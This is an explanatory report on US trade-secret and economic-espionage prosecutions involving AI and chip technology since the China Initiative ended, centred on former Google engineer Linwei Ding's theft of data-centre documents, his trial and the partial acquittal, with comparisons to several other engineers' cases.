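# AI trade-secret prosecutions after the China Initiative: the Linwei Ding case and its comparisons

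## What replaced the China Initiative, and which cases followed?

Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime in the United States. A trade secret is information, such as source code or a chip design, that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Stealing one to benefit a foreign government is a separate crime with a longer maximum sentence. Federal prosecutors have brought both charges against engineers accused of taking American technology to China, including, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI).

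The best-known AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer indicted in March 2024. A jury convicted him of espionage and theft in January 2026. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison.

From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and other national-security threats linked to China. The department prosecuted thefts of technology under the programme, but it also prosecuted university researchers over undeclared Chinese ties, and several of the cases against researchers collapsed. A year after the programme closed, the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, an enforcement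 group that works to keep advanced technology from hostile states. Ding's case came through the Strike Force.

### Two crimes in one act

Congress created both crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The U.S. Code defines them in *Theft of trade secrets* (section 1832) and *Economic espionage* (section 1831, 2021). The comparison below draws on these definitions, the penalty clause in section 1831, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014), an overview written for Congress.

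| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stand to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| What the thief must intend or know | That the taking will injure the owner and profit someone else | That the offence will benefit the foreign body |
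| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it | None |
| Maximum for an individual, per count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |

The same physical act can violate either section. Copying, photographing, downloading and uploading a secret without permission all count, so an engineer can commit either crime without removing a document from the building. The two offences differ in who benefits. An engineer who downloads his employer's source code to sell it to a privately owned Chinese carmaker commits theft under section 1832. To prove economic espionage under section 1831, prosecutors would have to connect the benefit to the Chinese state.

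The beneficiary of economic espionage can be a foreign government, a foreign agent or a foreign instrumentality. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a foreign agent as an officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate or representative of a foreign government. A foreign instrumentality is a company, institute or other body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs, so a company does not qualify merely by having its headquarters in China. Most of the recent cases arose in the federal courts of California, where the model jury instruction is the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. Its first element requires prosecutors to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant intended or knew that his actions would benefit one of these beneficiaries.

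Both offences also require the information to be a trade secret, and employees cannot make it one just by stamping it "confidential". The statutory definition covers almost any kind of financial, scientific, technical or engineering information, in any form, if it meets certain conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* divides these into three findings for the jury. The information must actually be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. And it must have independent economic value because it is secret. Facts that an employee has memorised can meet this test, though the instruction treats an employee's personal skills separately. This distinction matters in industries where engineers change jobs often, since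 much of what a good engineer brings to a new employer is experience from the old one.

### The China Initiative and its end

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, during the first Trump administration, and put its National Security Division in charge. Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, describes the initiative's purpose as countering threats to US national security from China. Michigan Public (2022) described it more narrowly, as countering Beijing's theft of American intellectual property.

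Theft cases under sections 1831 and 1832 fitted that purpose. The department also brought disclosure cases, in which prosecutors charged researchers with hiding foreign ties or funding from a university or grant agency, without alleging that anyone had stolen secrets. A professor who leaves a Chinese post off a grant application may have committed a crime, but proving it involves none of the elements in the table above. The evidence consists of forms, and the two sides argue over what the researcher had to declare and whether an omission was deliberate. Because the department had grouped these cases with industrial espionage under one name, that name became hard to defend once the disclosure cases began to fail. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the charges against the MIT professor Gang Chen, admitting that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, as Dechert's *Department of Justice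 "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022) recounts. The department ended the programme after losing high-profile cases against scientists of Chinese origin, according to Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022).

Matthew Olsen, who had taken over the National Security Division the previous November, announced the decision on February 23, 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that the Initiative had usefully focused attention on the Chinese government's conduct and that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions. But he said that by grouping cases under a heading with China's name on it, the department "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Civil rights groups had told him that the label fed a narrative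 of bias, and scientists had told him that the grant-fraud prosecutions were chilling research. Olsen treated this loss of trust as itself a security problem, because it alienated the communities that the Chinese government targets.

The speech changed the practice for disclosure cases, which the National Security Division would now actively supervise. Its lawyers would weigh the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material, and how closely the case was tied to national or economic security. They would then consider whether a civil or administrative remedy made more sense than prosecution. A researcher who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission and settled the related administrative inquiry would have a good argument against criminal charges.

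Olsen replaced the Initiative with a broader Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, which also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, but he announced no such retreat on theft. He named trade-secret theft among the Chinese government's methods and said that China "stands apart" from other adversaries. An engineer who copied source code for a Chinese company in 2021 faced much the same legal risk after the speech as before it, a point Dechert's title also makes.

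### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force followed on February 16, 2023. The Justice Department's National Security Division leads it jointly with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The other members at the start were the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US Attorneys' Offices (the local federal prosecutors) in 12 metropolitan regions. According to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, the members would focus on supercomputing, AI, advanced manufacturing equipment and materials, quantum computing and biosciences, and the states of concern were China, Iran, Russia and North Korea.

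The Strike Force is named after a kind of technology rather than a country, and its scope differs too. The China Initiative could cover both a chip theft and a defective grant form if each had a link to China. The Strike Force has no obvious reason to take up the grant form, but it has plenty of reason to pursue a Russian buyer of microelectronics. Its stated work begins with criminal violations of export law, followed by administrative enforcement of export controls, cooperation with companies and foreign governments, and the use of data analysis to build investigations. That list does not include trade-secret theft, but the Strike Force takes up such cases because the stolen technology often also needs an export licence.

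The Justice Department's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) reports that Strike Force members charged 14 cases in twelve months. Seven concerned technology for Russia, four concerned China and three concerned Iran. Only three, all in the China group, were against former employees accused of stealing proprietary information from American companies. Most of the others involved smuggling, sanctions or export controls. The Commerce Department also issued temporary denial orders against 29 entities, cutting off their access to controlled American goods. The Strike Force added the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and enforcement teams in North Carolina, Texas and Georgia that year.

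About eighteen months after the Strike Force launched, Matthew Axelrod of the Commerce Department said in a statement published by Texas Border Business that it had publicly charged 24 criminal cases. Five of the Strike Force's cases became public on September 16, 2024, according to Perkins Coie's *Strike Force Cases Highlight Focus on National Security Priorities* (2024).

These figures count charges, so they measure activity better than success. The first-year account reports one guilty plea, from a woman who had helped send electronic components to Russia. Some of the investigations also began long before the Strike Force existed. Agents had searched the homes of two of the three accused engineers in 2018 and 2020. The totals don't show how many of the cases prosecutors would have brought anyway.

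It is unclear whether the Strike Force still operates in late 2026. Neither department appears to have announced its end. But the Strike Force had counted the arrest of one of the three engineers among its results, and when federal prosecutors in Los Angeles announced his prison sentence in 2025, they credited several agencies and did not mention the Strike Force. The two departments still work together. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) updated the public in November on their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company.

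That same month the Justice Department created a body devoted to AI. According to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil AI cases and handle most of the department's dealings with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, quotes the new body's aim as ensuring that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad." This is broader than keeping technology out of foreign hands, and it could overlap with the Strike Force's work on AI.

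### The engineers

In May 2023, the Justice Department announced the Strike Force's first five prosecutions, two of them for theft. The defendant in one theft case was Weibao Wang, whom Apple had hired in 2016 to work on hardware and software for self-driving cars. Prosecutors allege that in November 2017 he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was developing self-driving cars, then waited more than four months to tell Apple he was leaving. After he left in April 2018, Apple's staff checked the network logs and saw that he had opened large amounts of confidential material shortly before his departure. Agents searched his home that June and found a great deal of Apple data. Wang told them he had no plans to travel, but he flew to Guangzhou that night on a one-way ticket.

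The indictment has six counts of theft or attempted theft, one for each category of secret. When a court unsealed it, Wang had been out of the United States for almost five years, and the Justice Department believed he was working for a Chinese competitor in autonomous vehicles. American courts do not ordinarily begin a trial without the defendant, so the charges may never reach a jury.

The Chinese state features much more in Liming Li's case. Li had worked since 1996 for two software companies in Southern California whose programs interpret high-precision measurements of manufactured parts. Manufacturers can use such software to make parts for nuclear submarines and military aircraft, and exporting it to China requires a Commerce Department licence. After the second company dismissed him in 2019, its security staff found him trying to copy files to a personal drive. On his work laptop they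 found a folder named "ChinaGovernment". According to the complaint, it held documents about his efforts to join the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese programme that offers money or posts to people who bring expertise from abroad. Other documents concerned plans to use his own firm, JSL Innovations, to supply Chinese businesses and government bodies.

In March 2020 Li agreed to become chief technology officer of a Chinese manufacturer, a job that required him to spend at least six months a year in China. Six months later, FBI agents searched his home and found millions of his former employers' files, some of them in folders labelled "JSL". They arrested him in May 2023 when he arrived at a California airport from Taiwan. Olsen said in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks* that the intended customers in one of the two software cases included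 Chinese state-owned enterprises. He did not say which case, but the description fits Li's better than Wang's. Even so, the complaint charged Li with theft of trade secrets, the crime with the 10-year maximum. The department's first-year account, from February 2024, records his arrest but no verdict.

The third engineer, Chenguang Gong, is the only one of the three with a reported sentence. A Los Angeles-area company hired him in January 2023 to manage the design of custom chips for its infrared sensors. Some detect nuclear missile launches from space, and others let military aircraft detect and evade heat-seeking missiles. Between late March and his dismissal on April 26, Gong moved more than 3,600 files to three personal storage devices, over 1,800 of them after he accepted a job with one of the company's main competitors. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of theft of trade secrets.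 The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* reports a sentence of 46 months, a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution.

Gong's links to China mostly predate the 2023 theft. From about 2014 to 2022, while working for other American technology companies, he repeatedly applied to Chinese talent programmes, stressing the military uses of what he proposed to build. In a 2019 email he wrote that he "took a risk" by travelling to China for the programmes because he worked for an American military company. Prosecutors argued at sentencing that the 2023 theft was the culmination of a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. But their announcement does not describe any delivery of the 2023 files to anyone in China, and the count he pleaded guilty to did not require one.

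Prosecutors had a folder named "ChinaGovernment" in one case and years of applications to Chinese state programmes in another, and both times they charged theft. The most likely reason is the burden of proof. Section 1832 covers a thief who means to enrich himself or a private company, so prosecutors don't have to prove to a jury who controls a Chinese firm or what the defendant knew about it. They began the same way with Ding. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four counts of theft, in an action that the Strike Force coordinated. Prosecutors later added economic espionage charges, and the judge overturned only those.

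The newest of these cases involves Iran. In February 2026 a grand jury in San Jose indicted three engineers: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Samaneh had been a hardware engineer at Google and Soroor an intern there. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* accuses them of taking secrets from Google and other firms and moving confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran. All three are Iranian nationals, and the Google secrets concern the Tensor processor in its Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). This phone processor is different from the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the chip Google designs for training and running AI models.

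*Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google* (San Jose Inside, 2026) reports that prosecutors say the couple photographed hundreds of computer screens over several months. On the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh allegedly took about 24 pictures of Khosravi's work screen, and a device linked to her opened them while she was in Iran. The *Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) charges conspiracy, theft and attempted theft under section 1832, plus obstruction. It contains no count under section 1831, so prosecutors don't need to prove that anyone in the Iranian government stood to gain.

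| Defendant | Technology | Charge | Alleged recipient or destination | Last reported outcome | Strike Force case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibao Wang | Apple's autonomous systems | Six counts of theft or attempted theft | Chinese developer of self-driving cars | Left for China in 2018; indictment unsealed in 2023 | Yes |
| Liming Li | Measurement software for manufacturing | Theft | Chinese companies, through his own firm | Arrested in 2023 | Yes |
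| Chenguang Gong | Missile-detection sensors | Theft | No recipient named; earlier bids for Chinese state funding | Guilty plea; 46 months | Yes |
| Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi | Google phone processor and other firms' secrets | Conspiracy, theft, attempted theft, obstruction | Iran | Indicted in February 2026 | Not established |

AI is less prominent in these cases than the Strike Force's list of technologies might suggest. Wang's case involves AI through self-driving cars, and the Iran-related case involves it at most indirectly, through a phone chip. Li's software and Gong's sensors are not meaningfully AI technology. Of the theft cases described here, only Ding's is about the systems companies use to train large AI models.

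Prosecutors also bring cases over AI technology without charging theft. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the indictment of three men for allegedly conspiring to divert high-performance servers to China in breach of export controls. In such a case the government has to prove where the goods were going and that the law forbade sending them there, but it doesn't have to prove that a trade secret was involved.

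### Attempts to bring the Initiative back

The closure drew immediate criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Biden DOJ scuttles Trump's China crackdown* (2022) presented it as a concession to some Democrats, university professors, left-wing activists and the Chinese Communist Party. Republicans in Congress also opposed it, and in September 2024 the House of Representatives passed the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act*, which would have set up a "CCP Initiative" inside the National Security Division. The Biden White House opposed the bill, the Senate did not vote on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Supporters then included an instruction to set up the initiative in the House's 2026 spending plans for the Justice Department, but Congress appears to have left the instruction out of the final spending law in January 2026.

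Supporters of a revival argue that China's effort to acquire American technology is exceptional in scale and that a dedicated programme keeps prosecutors and investigators working on it. Olsen conceded part of this when he credited the Initiative with focusing attention. Opponents answer that the label was harmful because it led people to believe that the department judged Chinese Americans by a different standard, and because it frightened researchers whom the United States wants to keep.

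Hardly anyone on either side objects to prosecuting an engineer who copies his employer's source code for a competitor. Prosecutors charged Wang, Li, Gong and Ding without the China Initiative, which weakens the claim that they lack the means to bring such cases. Supporters can still reply that a named programme would have produced more of them, and the record since 2022 cannot rule that out. It is harder to predict what a revived programme would do about disclosure cases, because Olsen's limits on them are department policy, and a later head of the division could drop them without a vote in Congress.

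## What did Linwei Ding take from Google, and how was he caught?

Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Linwei Ding copied about 1,255 internal Google documents to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors charged 105 of them as trade secrets. Those documents describe the chips, software and networks of the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Google's security staff noticed a smaller upload in December 2023, questioned Ding about it and closed the matter. About three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing.

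Prosecutors first alleged these events in an indictment in March 2024 and a fuller one in February 2025. At the trial in January 2026, they had to support the allegations with messages, computer logs and witnesses. The jury also saw a good deal of evidence that neither indictment mentions, including Ding's messages with a recruiter and a reference he seems to have faked.

### A job at Google and a search for another

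Ding, a Chinese national, finished college in Dalian in 2010 and moved to California at 23. He took a master's degree and worked for two chip-industry firms, according to an account of the trial by the news outlet The Wire China. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes his job as developing software for Google's supercomputing data centres, including software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs) run AI work efficiently. GPUs began as chips for video games, and most AI companies now train their models on them.

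Ding's job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the data centres. But his employment agreement barred him from using confidential information for anyone except Google, keeping copies after he left, or running a business in Google's line of work. He habitually took notes, and the Notes app on his work laptop held a summary of a self-help book alongside material from Google's intranet. His lawyers later told the jury that everything he copied was personal notes to help him remember his work.

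The indictments begin with the first upload and a job offer a few weeks later. The messages shown at trial begin in August 2020, when Ding started writing to a recruiter in China. From 2021 to early 2022, the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, without much success. Meituan thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another company worried that Google engineers might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google builds most of its infrastructure itself.

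### Rongshu and the uploads

In April 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, who ran a Beijing start-up called Rongshu and needed a chief technology officer. The two men spoke by video in May. On May 21, Ding uploaded the first 129 files to his personal account. Both indictments give the year as 2022. The Wire China mistakenly gives it as 2023 at one point, though the same article places the uploads in the same month as the call with Yuan. Ding uploaded more files in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600, including 55 of the documents later charged as trade secrets.

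In June, Rongshu formally offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and stock. He accepted without telling Google and kept his job there. In August, Yuan asked him to brief Rongshu's software team on Google's intranet and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents, but that a person could freely use their knowledge after leaving the job, so he evidently understood the difference between what he knew and what he had copied. He preferred to discuss the subject after he arrived in China.

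Ding was in China from October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while he was there. He and Yuan decided to pursue large AI models. By February they planned to buy many AI chips, preferably Nvidia's, and build a supercomputer that could train a large model. In March they hired a consultancy to help them raise $5 million to $8 million. Yuan named the project Zhisuan, meaning "smart computing". Its main product would be a cluster management system, the software that divides work among the thousands of chips in a data centre.

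The consultancy arranged meetings with several well-known investment firms in April, but none invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, asked for more detail on how the system would work. Around this time Ding uploaded a second batch of Google documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued in closing that he uploaded more whenever investors asked for technical detail. The dates are consistent with that argument. According to the indictment, Ding uploaded charged secrets until about April 17, 2023, the day Yuan told potential investors that Ding was Rongshu's technology chief. Other uploads continued until May 2. But prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the charged documents to an investor or anyone else.

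### What the documents contained

A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split the training among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Much of the difficulty lies in making them work together. Google uses TPUs, which it designs itself, and GPUs, which it buys from another company and puts in machines and networks of its own design. The second indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories.

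| Category | Documents | What this part of the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal specifications and instruction sets for the TPU's four main components | Carries out the main calculations, speeds up work on sparse data, reaches the memory and links the chip to other TPUs |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Combines chips into machines, machines into racks and racks into a supercomputer |
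| 3 | Design of the TPU software | Lets TPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of GPU machines and systems | Houses, powers, cools and connects thousands of GPUs |
| 5 | Design of the GPU software | Lets GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 6 | Specifications for a Google-designed chip component on the SmartNIC | Moves large amounts of data across a network with little delay |
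| 7 | Design of the SmartNIC software | Runs Google's high-performance and cloud networking on the card |

A SmartNIC is a network card that takes over communication work from a server's main processor. Categories 3 and 5 come closest to what Zhisuan proposed to sell.

Accounts differ on how many files Ding stole, partly because the government's count grew. Prosecutors alleged "more than 500" files in the first indictment and "more than 1,000" in the second. By the trial, the count was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), a report on the opening statements, gives the total as 14,000 files, but that is the number of pages. The 105 documents charged as trade secrets came to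 2,425 pages, about a sixth of the total pages. Prosecutors alleged that the other documents were also confidential but did not ask the jury to find that they were trade secrets.

### What a rival could build with them

Prosecutors argued that the documents were valuable mainly because they would save time. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years. Eslinger (2026), in *Stolen Google AI Info Valuable To Rivals And China, Jury Told*, reported that prosecutors also questioned an MIT computer science professor to show that the technology was non-public and extremely valuable.

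The defence called Steve Novak, a chip engineer, who said it was "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. According to Miller (2026), in *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*, Novak said some of the information would be valuable to competitors, but Eslinger (2026), in *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told*, reported the defence's view that the documents had minimal value to them. Ding's lawyers added that Google had already published some of the technology in patents. One compared each document to a single piece of a complex puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on the rest.

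Both sides' experts could be right. A company that cannot copy Google's data centre from these papers could still learn which designs worked and avoid years of failed attempts. It would also need chips, money and engineers, and would have to write the software itself, since the categories list designs and specifications rather than source code. The recruiter's messages give the defence some support, because they show a Chinese company doubting that experience with Google's systems would carry over to its own.

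Zhisuan's early plan was to buy Nvidia chips, so the software and networking designs Ding took would probably have helped it more directly than the internal details of a TPU. The TPU documents would have mattered more for designing new chips. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, prosecutors presented evidence that Ding also hoped to design chips with an entity controlled by the Chinese government.

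### Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023 and appears to have parted ways with Yuan. On May 30 he applied on Zhisuan's behalf to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator founded by Lu Qi, the former head of Microsoft's Bing. Prosecutors alleged in the indictments that Ding had already founded Zhisuan by then and was acting as its chief executive. The trial evidence suggests a more gradual start, since the name dated from March and Ding did not incorporate the company until October.

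Neither indictment describes how Ding got into the MiraclePlus programme. MiraclePlus asked for a product demonstration, and on August 19 Ding uploaded a video from his work computer and made it viewable to anyone with the link. Computer logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive opened it three days later. Prosecutors said that in the video Ding explained technology Google had built. If so, he showed some of Google's work to an outsider, but the video was not one of the charged documents, which he had uploaded months earlier.

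MiraclePlus also asked for references. Ding named a Google vice-president of engineering who had never met him, and gave an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created. When an intern at MiraclePlus emailed to ask for a call, the person using the account agreed and said he preferred phone to video. The next day, prosecutors said, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place, but Ding joined the programme at the end of August.

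That autumn he hired a small team and toured China looking for partners. Ding wrote to Lu Qi that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would co-invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan, and would provide computing power and project support if Lu took part in some form. Zhisuan and a research institute at a university in Sichuan agreed to apply together for government technology projects. When a colleague praised their pitch, Ding replied that he "won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now."

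On November 17, Ding sent his staff a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI. Three days later he signed an agreement giving MiraclePlus 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for investment. MiraclePlus's standard terms were $300,000 for a stake of that size. The State Department, which sanctioned Zhisuan in October 2026, says MiraclePlus provided the money, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

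Ding presented the company on November 24 at MiraclePlus's demo day in Beijing, where start-ups in the programme pitch to investors. On one slide, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of "cards" (boards that carry AI chips). On another, he proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform and adapt it to conditions in China. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a think tank under a Chinese ministry. The fundraising material from the spring had exaggerated his record, crediting Ding, a mid-level engineer at Google, with leading the design of its accelerator.

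### The inquiry that Google closed

Google had several systems that might have caught Ding earlier. They logged file transfers, checked for confidential material leaving the network and compared where employees badged in with where they logged on. The logs contained evidence of what he was doing, but none of it set off an alarm. The data-protection software relied partly on contextual information, such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. Ding removed that information by copying text and screenshots into the Notes app and exporting the notes as PDFs. The software was also tracking about six million uploads and downloads a day.

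On December 2, 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some contained information about Google employees, so security staff suspected that he might be planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video call on December 8. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one, and that the files were evidence of the work he had done. He then signed an affidavit stating that he had permanently deleted all the non-public Google information he held, and Fuller closed the case.

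Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. It was about one in the morning in China. Ding had given his badge to an intern and asked her to swipe it occasionally, and security footage later showed another employee using it on December 4, 6 and 8. In both indictments, prosecutors describe a Google alert for cases where an employee's badge and network connection appear in different places, but according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern told the court that Ding had not said he was going to China to raise money, and that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google introduced its return-to-office policy.

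Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called the work of Google's security staff "horrific". The 2022 uploads were hard to pick out among millions of others, which partly excuses Google for missing them at the time. The December inquiry is harder to excuse, because by then Google had a suspect and a reason to look at his history. It accepted his word and closed the case, and did not find the earlier uploads until the end of the month.

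### The tip and the search

Around early December, Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". On December 14 he booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for January 7, 2024. An internal Zhisuan memo, also dated December 14, describes plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

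That month he also downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer. Prosecutors say he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, so it was after he had signed the affidavit saying he had deleted everything. The download mattered in the later dispute over the espionage charges because both indictments place the thefts between June 2022 and April 2023.

Ding returned to California in late December and resigned by email on December 26, giving January 5 as his last day. On December 28 he tried to open several internal documents, including some he had no permission to see. That night a source outside the company, who has not been publicly identified, told Google about his presentation in Beijing. Security staff cut off his network access within about an hour. He came to the office the next morning, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted the exported PDFs and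 the voice-changing program from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. Google then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

Google collected Ding's laptop and phone on January 4 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents learned he was due to fly out in two days and rushed to obtain a warrant. At six in the morning on January 6, at least 18 officers broke down his door, handcuffed him and seized his devices and passport. In an interview that day, Ding said he had taken the notes only for his career and had not tried to sell anything. The judge excluded the interview because the agents had not read him his rights, so the jury never heard it. A week later the FBI searched his cloud accounts and found the files still there.

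### The two indictments

The first indictment, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on March 5, 2024, charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets. Two counts concerned versions 4 and 6 of the TPU, one concerned the GPU systems, and one concerned the cluster management software. Prosecutors described Ding's work for Rongshu and Zhisuan but did not allege that he meant to help the Chinese government.

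Prosecutors added that allegation on February 4, 2025, in the superseding indictment, which replaced the first. It had seven counts of theft, one for each category of secret, and seven of economic espionage covering the same categories and dates. The SmartNIC documents were new. To support the espionage counts, they cited the presentation on Chinese AI policy, the talent-programme application and the Zhisuan memo. All three date from November or December 2023, at least seven months after the last charged upload.

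## Why did Ding's theft convictions stand and his espionage convictions fall?

The espionage convictions fell mainly because the evidence that Ding was courting Chinese state bodies begins in September 2023, and he had finished uploading the charged documents that April. Prosecutors had to prove that when he stole the documents, he intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided in San Francisco, ruled in August 2026 that they had not. He left the theft convictions in place because theft required only that Ding meant to enrich himself or a start-up.

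### The June 2025 ruling

Ding's lawyers first moved to dismiss the espionage counts before trial. They argued that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, that Ding had never disclosed the secrets, and that the indictment did not properly allege an intent to benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria rejected all three arguments in June 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*.

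Chhabria wrote that the text of section 1831 does not require a foreign government to take part, even though the section's title includes the word "espionage." The text also does not require disclosure, so prosecutors can charge a thief who has not yet handed anything over. He concluded that a reputational, strategic or tactical benefit to a foreign government could be enough, because section 1831, unlike section 1832, does not limit the benefit to an economic one, and because the legislative history supported a wider meaning.

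The government had three theories of Ding's intent, and Chhabria was comfortable with only one. It rested on the internal Zhisuan memo about selling to public universities and municipal governments. An intent to provide services directly to government bodies was enough to let the charges proceed. The other theories were that Ding knew about China's AI initiatives and that he wanted to advance the country's AI goals. Chhabria thought it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the People's Republic "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing". He warned prosecutors that on those theories they would have to prove a benefit to the Chinese government, not just to China as a country.

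A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to the crime. The judge therefore did not weigh evidence of when Ding formed his intent, and the memo that helped the espionage counts survive the motion came months after the charged uploads.

### The trial and the verdict

At trial, the defence disputed that the documents were trade secrets. In closing arguments on January 28, 2026, Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. According to Bloomberg Government, Fondo also said that Google's staff didn't understand its confidentiality rating system.

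Information can be a trade secret even if many employees have access to it, as long as outsiders don't know it and the company takes reasonable care to protect it. Google's employees had signed confidentiality agreements, and the company monitored its network, though not very well. The argument about patents is stronger, because a published patent is not secret, but it affects only the information that the patent discloses. The jury had to mark on its verdict form which documents it considered stolen trade secrets, so it could reject some without rejecting the whole case.

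Fondo also said of the documents that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," and he accused the government of asking the jury to speculate. Not using the documents was a weak defence to theft, which is complete once someone takes a secret with the required intent. It was a stronger defence to the espionage counts, because a transfer to a state body would have been the most direct evidence of whom Ding meant to benefit.

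On January 29, the jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Chhabria let him remain free until sentencing, finding that he was neither a danger to the public nor a flight risk.

### The theft counts

Ding's lawyers asked for a judgment of acquittal on every count, or else a new trial. A judge can acquit after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. In June, Chhabria denied a separate request for a new trial based on the claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

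On June 29 Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when Ding uploaded the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. Intent to benefit either one was enough for theft. Ding did not incorporate Zhisuan until October 2023, but Chhabria described it as a company Ding was forming.

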